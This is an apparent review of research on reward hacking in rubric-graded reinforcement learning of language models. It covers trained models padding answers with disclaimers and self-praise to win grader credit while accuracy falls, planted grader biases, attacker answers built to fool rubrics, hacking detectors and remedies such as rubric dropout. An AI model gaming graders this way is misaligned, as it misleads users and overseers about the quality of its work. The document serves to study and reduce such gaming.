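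- Partial satisfaction (36.0 per cent): the criterion has several parts and the answer meets only some. Answer B's calculation without the reduced dose is an example.
- Implicit content treated as explicit (34.6 per cent): the grader fills in something that the answer never states. An answer might recommend 150 mEq and get credit for explaining why the correction is partial.
- Imprecise matching (29.4 per cent): the answer touches on the right subject but doesn't make the required point. A general remark about side effects might get credit as a warning about rapid correction.

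The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were almost the same for both graders, in both fields and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors come from rubric grading itself rather than from one model's weaknesses. However, GPT-5.4 was told that the grader had been fooled and asked to explain why, so the classification assumes that the panel was always right. GPT-5.4 also had to leave all subject matter out of its descriptions, which could make different errors look alike.

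### A warning sign from the model's own probabilities

Running three frontier models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign that needs no outside grader. They call it the self-internalization gap. The model first writes ten answers to each test question with the rubric in its prompt. The researchers then measure how probable the model finds those answers with the rubric and without it:

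gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with the rubric)

If the typical probability of a token is 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it, the gap is log 0.40 − log 0.50, or about −0.22. A gap close to zero means the model writes much the same answers with or without the rubric.

The gap rose and fell with the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 within the four main runs, and was at its best within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. With the weak graders, the gap closed for part of training, then levelled off or widened. The training grader's score did not help in deciding when to stop, because in every run it was highest at or near the end.

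In the same test, the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel on medical questions when its prompt included the rubric. That is about twice the best score in the weak-grader run, where the model answered without seeing the rubric. The untrained model could already write most of what the rubrics required, so training seems largely to have taught it to guess what a rubric would contain.

The gap can't reveal a fault in the rubric, since it only compares the model's ordinary answers with answers written to satisfy that rubric. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap was still narrowing at the final checkpoint, although other evidence suggests the answers had become worse by then.

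### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

That evidence comes from comparing the final model of this run with the untrained one on 500 medical questions. The panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of questions when it judged with the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 per cent when it judged without them. The panel also rated both sets of answers from 1 to 7.

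| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long, averaging about 5,800 characters compared with 2,100. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics encouraged this. They sorted 12,956 criteria by what each one checks and found that 90.2 per cent of the weight is for including something, such as a fact, a safety warning or a style of presentation, and only 8.6 per cent is for being correct or leaving something out. A rubric's author can list the facts an answer needs far more easily than the ways it could mislead or ramble.

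During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent. The share rose most for safety disclaimers, from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent. The share of correctness and restraint criteria that it met fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. With these weights, the gain in inclusion added about 13 points to the total score. Failing every correctness and restraint criterion would have subtracted only about 4, so the model's reward would still have risen.

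This shows that the rubrics allowed such a decline, but not that the weights caused it. Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the model with different weights, and they describe their evidence as correlational. Longer answers contained more false claims mainly because they contained more claims. Among answers to the same question, those that met more inclusion criteria tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20) but not a higher share of false ones (−0.01).

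The judges' instructions may partly explain their preference for the untrained model. The judges had to count false claims and score an answer with many items and several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it penalises long answers even when their error rate is no higher. Language-model judges usually favour long answers, so their best-known bias does not explain the result. People may well have agreed with the judges, since human raters in the PrefBERT study also gave low marks to a model whose answers had become very long.

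Switching from the weak grader to the strong one reduced the fall in overall quality but did not eliminate it. With GPT-5.4 as the only judge, the fall shrank from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 points in science. Even in the science run with the strong grader, the trained model won only 37.6 per cent of comparisons made without a rubric.

The effect was also weaker on HealthBench, where correctness and restraint carry 22.5 per cent of the weight. The same trained model's overall rating was only 0.24 points below the untrained model's, and judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model on 57 per cent of questions, excluding ties. The 78.4 per cent figure therefore seems to depend a good deal on the kind of question, and should not be generalised to all rubric training.

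### Training against planted biases

Mahmoud and colleagues had to infer what their model was exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by adding known biases to a grader. In their test environment, CHERRL, one copy of Qwen3.5-27B grades an answer with the rubric, and a second copy checks for a feature that has nothing to do with the task. The reward is:

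reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The rubric score runs from 0 to 1, so the bonus is large. Suppose four answers have rubric scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and only the lowest-scoring one contains the feature. The bonus raises its reward to 1.0, the highest in the group, so GRPO makes that answer more likely. If none of the four contains the feature, the bonus has no effect, so a model has to produce the feature by chance before training can reinforce it.

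The team trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. They planted four biases in each dataset, one per training run.

| Questions | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | polite or reassuring closing | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | "feel free" closing | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | "empower" and related wording | 116 | 1.09 |
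| VerInstruct | three-part structure | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | praise of its own answer | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | praise of its own answer | 478 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | polite or reassuring closing | none | – |
| HealthBench | fixed structure | none | – |

The onset is the step at which the average reward exceeds the average rubric score by a set amount and the feature has become common among top-scoring answers. Wang and colleagues tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most frequent result. Because the average gap between the two scores is half the share of answers with the feature, the lowest gap threshold, 0.08, is reached when 16 per cent of answers have it. The onset therefore marks when the feature has spread, and quality may start to fall earlier or later.

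The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A value of 1 means the feature was unrelated to quality, and a value below 1 means it was more typical of bad answers. Models took much longer to adopt self-praise, which at first appeared mostly in bad answers. This makes sense, because the rubric score then favoured answers without it, while the bonus rewarded it. There were only six runs, though, and the size of the bonus also affects the onset. For the "feel free" closing, a bonus of 0.3 delayed the onset to step 133 and a bonus of 1.0 brought it forward to step 70.

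Once a model had found a trick, its use of that trick usually rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The three-part structure spread more slowly, perhaps because it was hard for the model to produce. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced that structure in only 66 per cent of attempts, compared with 95 per cent or more for the other features.

In the two settings without hacking, Wang and colleagues suspect that the feature was too rare for the model to find in the time available. If so, a training run without hacking doesn't show that the grader is sound, since hacking might still appear in a longer run.

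Training with a planted bias in the grader produced lower scores than training without one, but sometimes still improved on the starting model. On HealthBench, the starting model scored 42.8, and training with an unmodified grader raised the score to 47.4. The score rose to only 44.4 with the "feel free" bias and 43.2 with the polite closings, and it fell to 36.1 with self-praise. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, training without a planted bias raised the score from 31.7 to 33.3. The three models that had learned to exploit a planted bias in the VerInstruct runs scored between 23.7 and 27.3, below the starting model.

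### Finding the onset in training logs

Because the onset of hacking is known in CHERRL, Wang and colleagues could test programs that search for hacking. Their own program, the Reward Hacking Detection Agent, is a language model with tools for reading answers, counting patterns and running calculations. It has access to the questions, rubrics, answers, training steps and total rewards, but not the bonus or the separate rubric score. In successful cases, it compared early and late answers, identified a possible trick, measured how common the trick was at several steps, and narrowed down when it spread.

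| Detector | Total error over six runs (steps) | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection agent with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 274 | 0 |
| Fixed monitor of the model's reasoning | 217 (three runs) | 3 |

The agent's estimates were off by 20 steps on average. Of the 120 steps of total error, 82 came from the three-part structure, whose onset is hard to define because it spread so gradually. In four runs the estimate fell within the range given by the different thresholds, and in the other two it was 5 and 6 steps early. Claude Code, a general programming agent, did worse with the same underlying model, so the agent's search method seems to help. Each analysis cost about five US cents.

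The evaluation included only the six runs in which hacking occurred, so it gives no false-alarm rate, which a developer would need before stopping an expensive run on the agent's advice. The agent also worked on complete logs from finished runs, and a trick is harder to spot when it has only just begun to spread. In the "feel free" run, the agent misidentified the trick, naming growing length as the mechanism even though it cited the phrase as evidence.

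### Models as the standard

Both studies rely mainly on language models to judge whether answers have improved. As in the 2022 simulation, judges that share a weakness with the training grader would miss some of the hacking. The judges could also report hacking where people would see none.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared their graders with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. They measured agreement using macro F1, as in HealthBench's check of its own grader.

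| Grader | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| Strong training grader | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Weak training grader | 76.3 | 74.5 |

The weak grader agreed with the experts less often than the panel did, which supports the main finding about weak graders. The strong grader agreed with them about as often as the panel did. The panel rejected 15 to 28 per cent of the credits the strong grader gave, but the experts might often have sided with the grader, so some of those credits may have been correct. Panel members agreed with the panel's majority on 95 to 97 per cent of criteria, which makes the panel look more authoritative than its agreement with experts justifies.

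The experts also marked only answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and agreement could be lower on answers from models trained against a grader. They judged single criteria, and there is no comparable human check of the finding that the untrained model gave better medical answers overall.

Wang and colleagues rely less on their judge to identify the onsets, because they know which feature they rewarded. To check the rubric scores, two of them regraded answers from 24 points in training. Their scores differed from the grader's by an average of 0.095 on a 0-to-1 scale. Because they used the same rubrics, this small check can't show whether a high rubric score meant a good answer.

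### Expert judgements of a trained model

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train Qwen3-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model, to write research plans, and had human experts judge the results. A language model extracted the research goal and a rubric from each of 6,872 published machine-learning papers, and a second model cut each rubric to ten criteria. One goal was to design a way to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools.

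The grader was a frozen copy of the model from before training. It could see the rubric, which the model in training could not, so its task was easier than writing a plan. It counted a criterion as met only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, such as being specific, free of overlooked flaws and efficient in cost and effort. Plans had kept getting longer in early experiments, so the team penalised any plan of more than 750 words.

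Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 goals. Three experts judged the plans for each goal and had 45 minutes for each comparison.

| Question | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Meets the stated requirements | 77.1% |
| Soundness of the investigation | 72.5% |
| Likely research outcome | 73.4% |
| Clarity about what to do | 43.7% |
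| Feasibility, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

The overall preference has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Where all three experts agreed, they chose the trained model 31 times and the untrained one twice. The average mark rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10, where 8 meant a plan with only minor mistakes. When the experts applied the rubrics, the trained model met 79.8 per cent of the criteria and the untrained one met 73.8 per cent. The experts also considered 84 per cent of the machine-written criteria at least necessary for a good plan. These improvements are substantial for a method that used no human grading in training, but nobody carried out the plans to see whether they worked.

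The evidence for other gains comes from model judges. A panel of three frontier models scored trained versions at least 10 per cent higher, in relative terms, on goals from machine learning, medicine and a broad set of preprints. Training on medical goals improved machine-learning plans by 15 per cent, so the model probably learned general planning habits and not just the usual criteria in machine-learning rubrics. In a smaller experiment judged by Claude Sonnet 4, supervised training on reference plans lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's rubric score from 12.0 to 3.4 per cent, while training on rubrics raised it to at least 21.7 per cent.

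The experts' objections resemble the decline that Mahmoud and colleagues found. In both studies, the trained model covered more of the rubric but became less concise. The experts still preferred the trained model overall. The limit on length may explain this, since the medical answers were free to triple in length. The guidelines attached to each criterion, the shorter training, or the use of human judges may also explain it. The studies differ in too many ways to separate these possible causes.

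Goel and colleagues also saw their grader begin to fail. Until about step 120, its scores rose together with those of Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model used as a check. After that, the grader's scores kept rising, but Claude's no longer rose with them. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the weaker model's scores. On cost and effort, the grader's scores improved while Claude's declined. The experts' low marks for feasibility suggest that Claude's scores were more accurate on this point.

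The team used this comparison to choose the step-100 model that the experts judged. The 70 per cent preference is therefore evidence for rubric training with a length limit and an early stop chosen with the help of a stronger grader. A developer training the most capable model available would have no stronger grader to use, and Goel and colleagues accept that human experts would then have to do the checking.

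The model panel would have been a poor substitute for the experts on individual plans. Its majority verdicts agreed with the experts' consensus at a kappa of only 0.297, even though both favoured the trained model overall. The experts saw no plans from later in training, so the study can't show whether they would have noticed the decline after step 120 or how much it would have mattered to them.

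## Tests of remedies

Researchers have tried to limit reward hacking by changing the reward, the rubric, the grader or the way they evaluate finished systems. Several remedies seem to help, but in nearly every test the evidence comes from other language models rather than people. In one of the most detailed tests, stopping training at the right moment would have preserved more quality than the remedy did.

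### Hiding part of the rubric

A model graded on the same kinds of criteria at every step can learn one easy trick and use it everywhere. If many rubrics ask for a well-organised answer, for example, it can start with a tidy list whatever the question. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make such tricks less reliable by leaving a random part of each rubric out of the reward at every training step. All 16 answers to a question are graded on the same reduced rubric, because GRPO would otherwise compare scores based on different criteria.

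Suppose two answers each score 4 points above their group's average. The first owes its whole lead to one criterion, and the second leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If the program drops each criterion with probability f, then:

average lead = (1 − f) × full lead

variance of the lead = f(1 − f) × sum of the squared leads on the single criteria

With f = 0.5, both answers keep an average lead of 2 points, but its standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. Dropout therefore makes the reward noisier for answers that depend on a single criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this only as an intuition for why the method might work.

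The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training grader. Every 20 steps, a much more expensive reference grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the models' answers to separate questions with separate rubrics. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score from the reference grader peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers kept rising, to 72 per cent. In science, the reference score fell from 67.5 to about 46 per cent. The table shows average reference scores over steps 400 to 600.

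| Model | Medical: no dropout | 30% | 50% | Science: no dropout | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The science gains for the 8B model are fairly convincing, but the medical gains may be noise. Only one run in the table was repeated, the 4B medical run with 50 per cent dropout. The repeat scored 23.1, slightly below the run without dropout. The original run and its repeat differed by 3.1 points, which is more than any medical gain in the table.

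The recommended dropout rate of 30 to 50 per cent is also uncertain. In medical runs, the 8B model scored 28.5 with 40 per cent dropout, slightly less than the 28.7 it scored with 20 per cent. With 60 per cent it scored 27.7, which was lower than without dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

Dropout barely changed a model's highest score; it mainly slowed the decline afterwards. Stopping the ordinary 8B science run at its peak would have given a score of 67.5, about 10 points above the late average with dropout. But finding the peak requires a better grader than the one used in training, and dropout gives some protection to a developer who stops too late.

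No people graded these answers, but the decline without dropout was probably real. The late answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of those in science reached the length limit.

Rubrics often repeat a requirement. In one about nursemaid's elbow, a childhood injury, three differently worded criteria cover the fact that the injury becomes rare after the age of five. If each criterion has a 50 per cent chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5 per cent of the time, so an answer that satisfies them usually still earns credit. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes whole groups rather than single criteria.

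Block Dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six combinations of model size and subject. The largest gain is doubtful because it comes from the later of two runs of each method, and in the earlier runs ordinary dropout was ahead by 26.2 to 25.1.

### Rewarding both support and coverage

Dropout leaves the content of the rubric alone, so it can't help if the rubric rewards only the inclusion of facts and never their accuracy. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, compared five rewards that treat accuracy and coverage differently. They built them from three parts:

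- Support (S) is 1 if a language model finds no unsupported or contradicted sentence in the answer, and 0 otherwise.
- Coverage (C) is 0.8 times the share of the rubric's required points that the answer contains. Once it contains them all, optional points can add up to 0.2.
- Preference (P) is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise.

One of the rewards also counts the supported sentences, F. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B. The first three result columns are averages over four sets of factual questions, and the last is the win rate against a fixed model on creative writing.

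| Reward | Fully supported answers | Coverage | Claims per answer | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| S | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| S + 0.1 log(1 + F) + 0.1 P | 30.8% | 0.418 | 19.9 | 20.6% |
| 0.5 S + 0.5 C | 25.8% | 0.480 | 23.0 | 18.0% |
| 0.5 S + 0.4 C + 0.1 P | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 | 29.2% |
| C | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 | 37.6% |

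Rewarding support alone nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the model wrote less. In an early run with a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, answers became very short within a few steps, so the researchers had to add a penalty for very short answers. Rewarding coverage alone produced more than twice as many claims per answer but far fewer fully supported answers.

The reward that combines all three parts was the only one that improved on both starting models in support and in the two tests on other tasks. Under this reward, any fully supported answer earns at least 0.5 and any answer with an unsupported sentence earns at most 0.5, so coverage can never make up for an unsupported sentence. Coverage still matters because most of the starting model's answers contain at least one unsupported sentence, and among those answers only coverage and preference determine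 which ones training reinforces.

The table makes the loss of coverage from rewarding support alone look more certain than it is. About 70 per cent of the loss comes from one question set, which the model has to answer from memory. Coverage on that set fell below 0.05 with every reward, even the one for coverage alone, so the support reward can't be the main cause of the drop there. On the other three sets, average coverage fell only from 0.48 to 0.43.

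Language models did all the judging. GPT-4.1 judged the creative writing, and it may have favoured the coverage-only model partly because that model wrote longer answers. The results for the DeepSeek model point in the same direction, but some figures differ between the paper's summary and detailed tables.

### Updating and repairing rubrics

A fixed rubric has no criterion against a trick its author didn't foresee. One response is to keep adding criteria during training, as with DR Tulu, a 2025 model for long research reports. Online rubric elicitation, also from 2025, derives new criteria by comparing the model's current answers with reference answers. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *Rubric Armor* that such methods react only to behaviour the model has already shown. Their method, RubricArmor, searches for weaknesses before training begins.

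RubricArmor starts from a rubric written by a language model. An attacker, also a language model, writes an answer that is meant to meet every criterion but fail the task. If the grader gives this answer full marks and a separate judge, who doesn't see the rubric, confirms a serious defect, another model revises the rubric. The program keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the valid criteria are intact. It repeats this for up to seven rounds.

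For example, a rubric might check only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that also places Paris in Asia would get full marks, so the repaired rubric includes a check for that error.

The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which the better answer was already known. On average, the better answer got the higher score in 77.1 per cent of cases with the repaired rubrics, compared with 70.1 per cent with the unrepaired rubrics and 74.0 per cent with the best competing method. Some of the labels were based on objective correctness, so this result doesn't depend entirely on a model's judgement. When the attacker only described possible defects without writing an answer, accuracy was only 71.7 per cent, so most of the gain came from testing the rubric on actual bad answers.

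The researchers then used the rubrics to train three small models on 2,000 user requests. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark measure. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, Qwen2.5-7B's length-corrected win rate was 28.9 per cent before training. It rose to 30.2 per cent with unrepaired rubrics, 32.4 with the best competing method and 33.6 with RubricArmor.

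GPT-4.1 judged these benchmarks, and its smaller version, GPT-4.1 mini, supplied the training rewards, so the gains over the starting model may partly reflect shared preferences. This matters less for comparisons between the methods, which all used the same grader. *Rubric Armor* calls its evidence of reduced reward hacking indirect, because it consists of better final scores rather than a direct count of exploited criteria. One underlying model acts as attacker, judge and repairer, so defects it can't detect are likely to remain.

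### A stress test for generated rubrics

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used attacks to measure how easily generated rubrics can be exploited. Each question calls for a firm conclusion that the supplied evidence can't support, so an honest answer has to explain why no such conclusion is possible. Each question also comes with a certificate listing which claims the evidence allows and which it rules out.

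One question asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, although the evidence contains no prevention trials. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full credit on one criterion for the figure 0.0 per cent, which would be justified only if a lack of trials proved that the drug had no effect. An answer giving that figure scored 100 out of 100, and an honest answer scored 36.

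For each question, a language model wrote a rubric without seeing the certificate. Claude Opus 5 then wrote an answer designed to score well on the rubric. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded this attacking answer and an honest one, and Claude Opus 5 checked the attacking answer against the certificate. The attack succeeded if its answer violated the certificate but scored at least as high as the honest one. The table shows the success rate for some of the 11 models that wrote rubrics, and for two fixed rubrics.

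| Source of the rubric | 150 questions | 45 hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 26% | 82% |
| Generic rubric that rewards decisive answers | – | 64% |
| Rubric written from the certificate | – | 0% |

The rates on the hard questions are high partly because the researchers picked questions on which attacks had already succeeded against at least two of three rubric writers. Still, seven of the 11 models wrote rubrics that were at least as easy to exploit as the generic one. This may be because the attacker can see from detailed criteria exactly which unsupported claim to make. The zero in the last row shows that better rubrics are possible, but it isn't independent evidence, because the same certificates supplied both the criteria and the final check.

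Telling the rubric writers to reward faithful use of the evidence helped somewhat. On the hard questions, the success rate fell from 36 to 22 per cent for Claude Opus 5, from 42 to 36 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67 to 49 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. Only the fall for Claude Sonnet 5 was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correcting for the three comparisons.

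The results were much better without an attacker. For 18 of the hard questions, Claude Sonnet wrote five answers each without seeing the rubric. For five questions, none of the answers was honest. For each of the other 13, the rubric gave its top score to an honest answer. This is reassuring about using the rubric to pick the best of five answers, but it is weak evidence about training models against it.

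Human checking was slight. One of the researchers judged 40 answers without seeing the automatic verdicts and agreed with 38 of them.

### Combining graders and holding them out

Developers can also reward an answer only if several graders accept it, or keep one grader out of training and use it to check the results. Both methods work only to the extent that the graders make different mistakes.

Suppose three graders each accept 20 per cent of bad answers. If their mistakes are independent, all three accept only 0.8 per cent. But if half of each grader's mistakes are on the same answers, all three accept about 10 per cent. If an answer earns the reward only when all three graders accept it, training pushes the model towards the bad answers that they all accept. A held-out grader with the same weakness would accept those answers too, so checking against it would not reveal the problem.

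Mukherjee and colleagues' comparison with human raters showed that graders share weaknesses. Earlier experiments with combined reward models had limited success (*Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking*, 2024).

Held-out graders can still be useful, for example to decide when to stop training, as Goel and colleagues did. But the choice of held-out grader can greatly change the result. Qin and colleagues had three models check 45 attacking answers against the same certificates. Claude Opus 5 found successful attacks in 33 per cent of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 67 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 76 per cent.

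Both other models flagged every attack that Claude Opus 5 had flagged, so they probably applied a stricter standard, not an unrelated one. The experiment can't show which standard was right. Claude Opus 5 had also written the 45 rubrics, so a checker from another model family would have been safer.

### Fitting a grader to human labels

Human labels can correct the errors that graders share, but they are expensive. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program designed to need few of them. The program has a language model propose criteria for a task, adds suitable metrics from a library of 48, and scores some labelled examples with all of them. It then weights each metric by how closely its scores vary with the human labels, keeps about five, and combines them into one score. In three tests that varied the number of labels, agreement with people stopped improving at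 about 80.

With Qwen3-32B as the underlying model, AutoMetrics agreed with human ratings better than a plain language-model grader on all five tasks, but most of the gains were small. For the helpfulness of chatbot answers, tau rose from 0.334 to 0.342, which still leaves about a third of pairs in the wrong order. For product descriptions, it rose from 0.272 to 0.382. With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, AutoMetrics did worse than the plain grader on travel plans, with a tau of −0.03 compared with 0.20.

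Ryan and colleagues also optimised an airline customer-service agent against such a metric. This test did not involve long answers or human labels; the labels recorded whether the agent had completed each task correctly. An optimiser rewrote the agent's prompt to raise the AutoMetrics score, and success on 25 test tasks rose from 60 to 72 per cent. Optimising directly for task success gave 68 per cent, one task fewer.

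This gain is more trustworthy than one measured by another language model, because a program could check whether each task had succeeded. However, rewriting a prompt optimises a metric much less strongly than reinforcement learning does. A grader fitted to 80 labels of ordinary answers is also not fitted to the unusual answers that training produces, so developers would need to collect new labels as the model changes.

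### Hidden criteria and human-made nuggets

The remaining remedies limit what a system's builders know about how it will be graded. The experiments with Crucible show why organisers should keep nuggets and grading prompts secret. With blind submission, as in TREC's Auto-Judge track, teams submit their work before they can see the material used to score it.

Keeping a grader secret doesn't prevent others from imitating it. The University of Waterloo team raised its automatic ranking with a grader that only resembled the official one. A grader is also harder to keep secret during training, because every reward gives the model some information about it. Developers can still keep a separate set of questions and rubrics for checking, as in the Rubric Dropout experiments.

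*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) proposes that people decide what a good answer should contain and that language models only look for it. An expert reads answers from unnamed systems in random order, highlights important passages or makes notes, and marks each point as essential, desirable or something to avoid. A language model then turns the notes into consistently worded nuggets. Before accepting a nugget, the expert can see which answers would match it.

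This order is meant to prevent anchoring, people's tendency to accept a suggestion when they see it before forming an opinion. Anchoring may have influenced the TREC assessors who edited machine-made nuggets. Including nuggets that an answer should avoid also allows the score to penalise false statements.

The tool is a prototype, and Dietz reports no test of whether its nuggets are better. The tool also leaves the matching to a language model, and matching was the main source of disagreement with assessors at RAGTIME.

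### A validation protocol

Together, these studies suggest a way to validate a grader before and during optimisation. Researchers have tried most of the steps separately, some only in part.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Report agreement on single answers, not just on whole systems | Tested with human judgements |
| Report agreement among the best systems | Tested with human judgements, though on few questions |
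| Include systems tuned or trained on the grader in the agreement study | Partly tested, mainly in a simulation of retrieval systems |
| Check the trained model with unseen questions and a held-out grader | Tested; experts confirmed the benefit at one point in training |
| Repeat the check with a grader from another model family | Tested on one set of attacks, without people |
| Hide nuggets and prompts until systems are final | Recommended; experiments show only the harm of disclosure |
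| Have people write the nuggets before seeing a machine's suggestions | Tried at TREC; Dietz's tool for it is untested |
| Have people judge new answers at several points in training | Recommended |

The last step matters most for training, because it can reveal errors that all the graders share. People should compare answers from different stages without knowing which stage each came from, and give an overall preference as well as apply the rubric. Otherwise they could miss a decline like the one Mahmoud and colleagues found.

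About 400 comparisons are enough to estimate a preference to within 5 percentage points. The experts in Xu and colleagues' study needed 15 to 30 minutes per question, so 400 comparisons would take 100 to 200 hours for each pair of versions. Few developers could do this every 20 steps, so they would have to use less laborious signals to decide when to ask experts for comparisons. Possible signals include a widening gap between the training grader's scores and a held-out grader's, the self-internalization gap, and new habits found by automatic searches of training logs.
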